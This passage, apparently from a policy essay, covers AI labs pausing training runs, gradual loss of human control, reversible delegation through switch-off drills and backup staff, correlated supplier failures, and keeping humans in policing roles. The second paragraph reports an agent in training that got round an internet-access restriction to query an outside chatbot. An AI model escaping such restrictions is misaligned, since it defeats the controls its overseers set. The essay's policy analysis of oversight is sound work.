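OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that run began, OpenAI started to release its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

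OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. The company ended that training run and paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It said it would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for release in October, according to Reuters.

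These pauses count against the claim that competition already makes stopping impossible. Two leading rivals stopped valuable work within weeks of each other, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed voluntary pauses as unable to change the race between states. But the pauses were partial and came after the harm, and the companies chose when to end them. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack seven days after the attack ended, the kind of delay Wiener had worried about in 1960.

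It is also much easier to stop training a model than to withdraw one that people rely on. A company that pauses a training run loses time and money, but patients still get their medication. The pauses therefore do not show what would happen if a hospital system or a city's care robots had to stop for two weeks. Competition has already weakened one promise to pause. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

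### Keeping delegation reversible

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups, retained human expertise and tested procedures for working without AI. A backup that exists only on paper is of little use, as the example of the care homes and their agency shows. A regulator could require essential services to switch off an AI system for a day, first at one site with extra staff and later at many sites in the same region. The larger exercise is needed because a test at one site would not reveal that the homes had all planned to call the same 500 carers.

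Keeping human experts in practice costs money every year and brings in nothing until something fails. A hospital that pays ten extra nurses to stay in practice will look inefficient beside one that doesn't. If competition drives the problem, a rule requiring such a reserve has to bind all the competitors, or a tax on all of them has to fund it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies will try to evade any costly rule, and that countries without such rules may grow faster. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps that need international agreement to last.

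Having several suppliers helps only if they do not fail together. Suppose three robot companies each have an outage on one day in 100. If the outages are independent, all three will be down at once about one day in a million. If all three use the same cloud service, and it fails one day in 1,000, they will be down together at least a thousand times as often. A city that buys from three companies should ask whose AI model, chips and servers each one uses.

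Governments would also need to know how much influence people were losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would show how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. The switch-off exercises would measure that more directly by showing the time and cost of working without a system for a week.

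Hardly anyone looks for gradual loss of control the way companies look for other AI dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists it among six catastrophic risks. Leading AI companies typically test for three of the others: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, hacking, and sudden loss of control. A company could hardly test for gradual loss by examining a model, because that risk depends on, for example, how many hospitals use the model and whether they have kept their nurses.

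Policing and the army need a stricter rule than other services, because humans in those jobs can refuse orders, and that ability is a safeguard. A state could require that humans make arrests, guard prisons and control weapons, in numbers large enough for their refusal to matter, even after robots can do the work more cheaply. Its generals would object that a rival without such a rule might win a war. That objection is weaker for prisons and street patrols, which don't compete with foreign armies, so a legislature could start with those.
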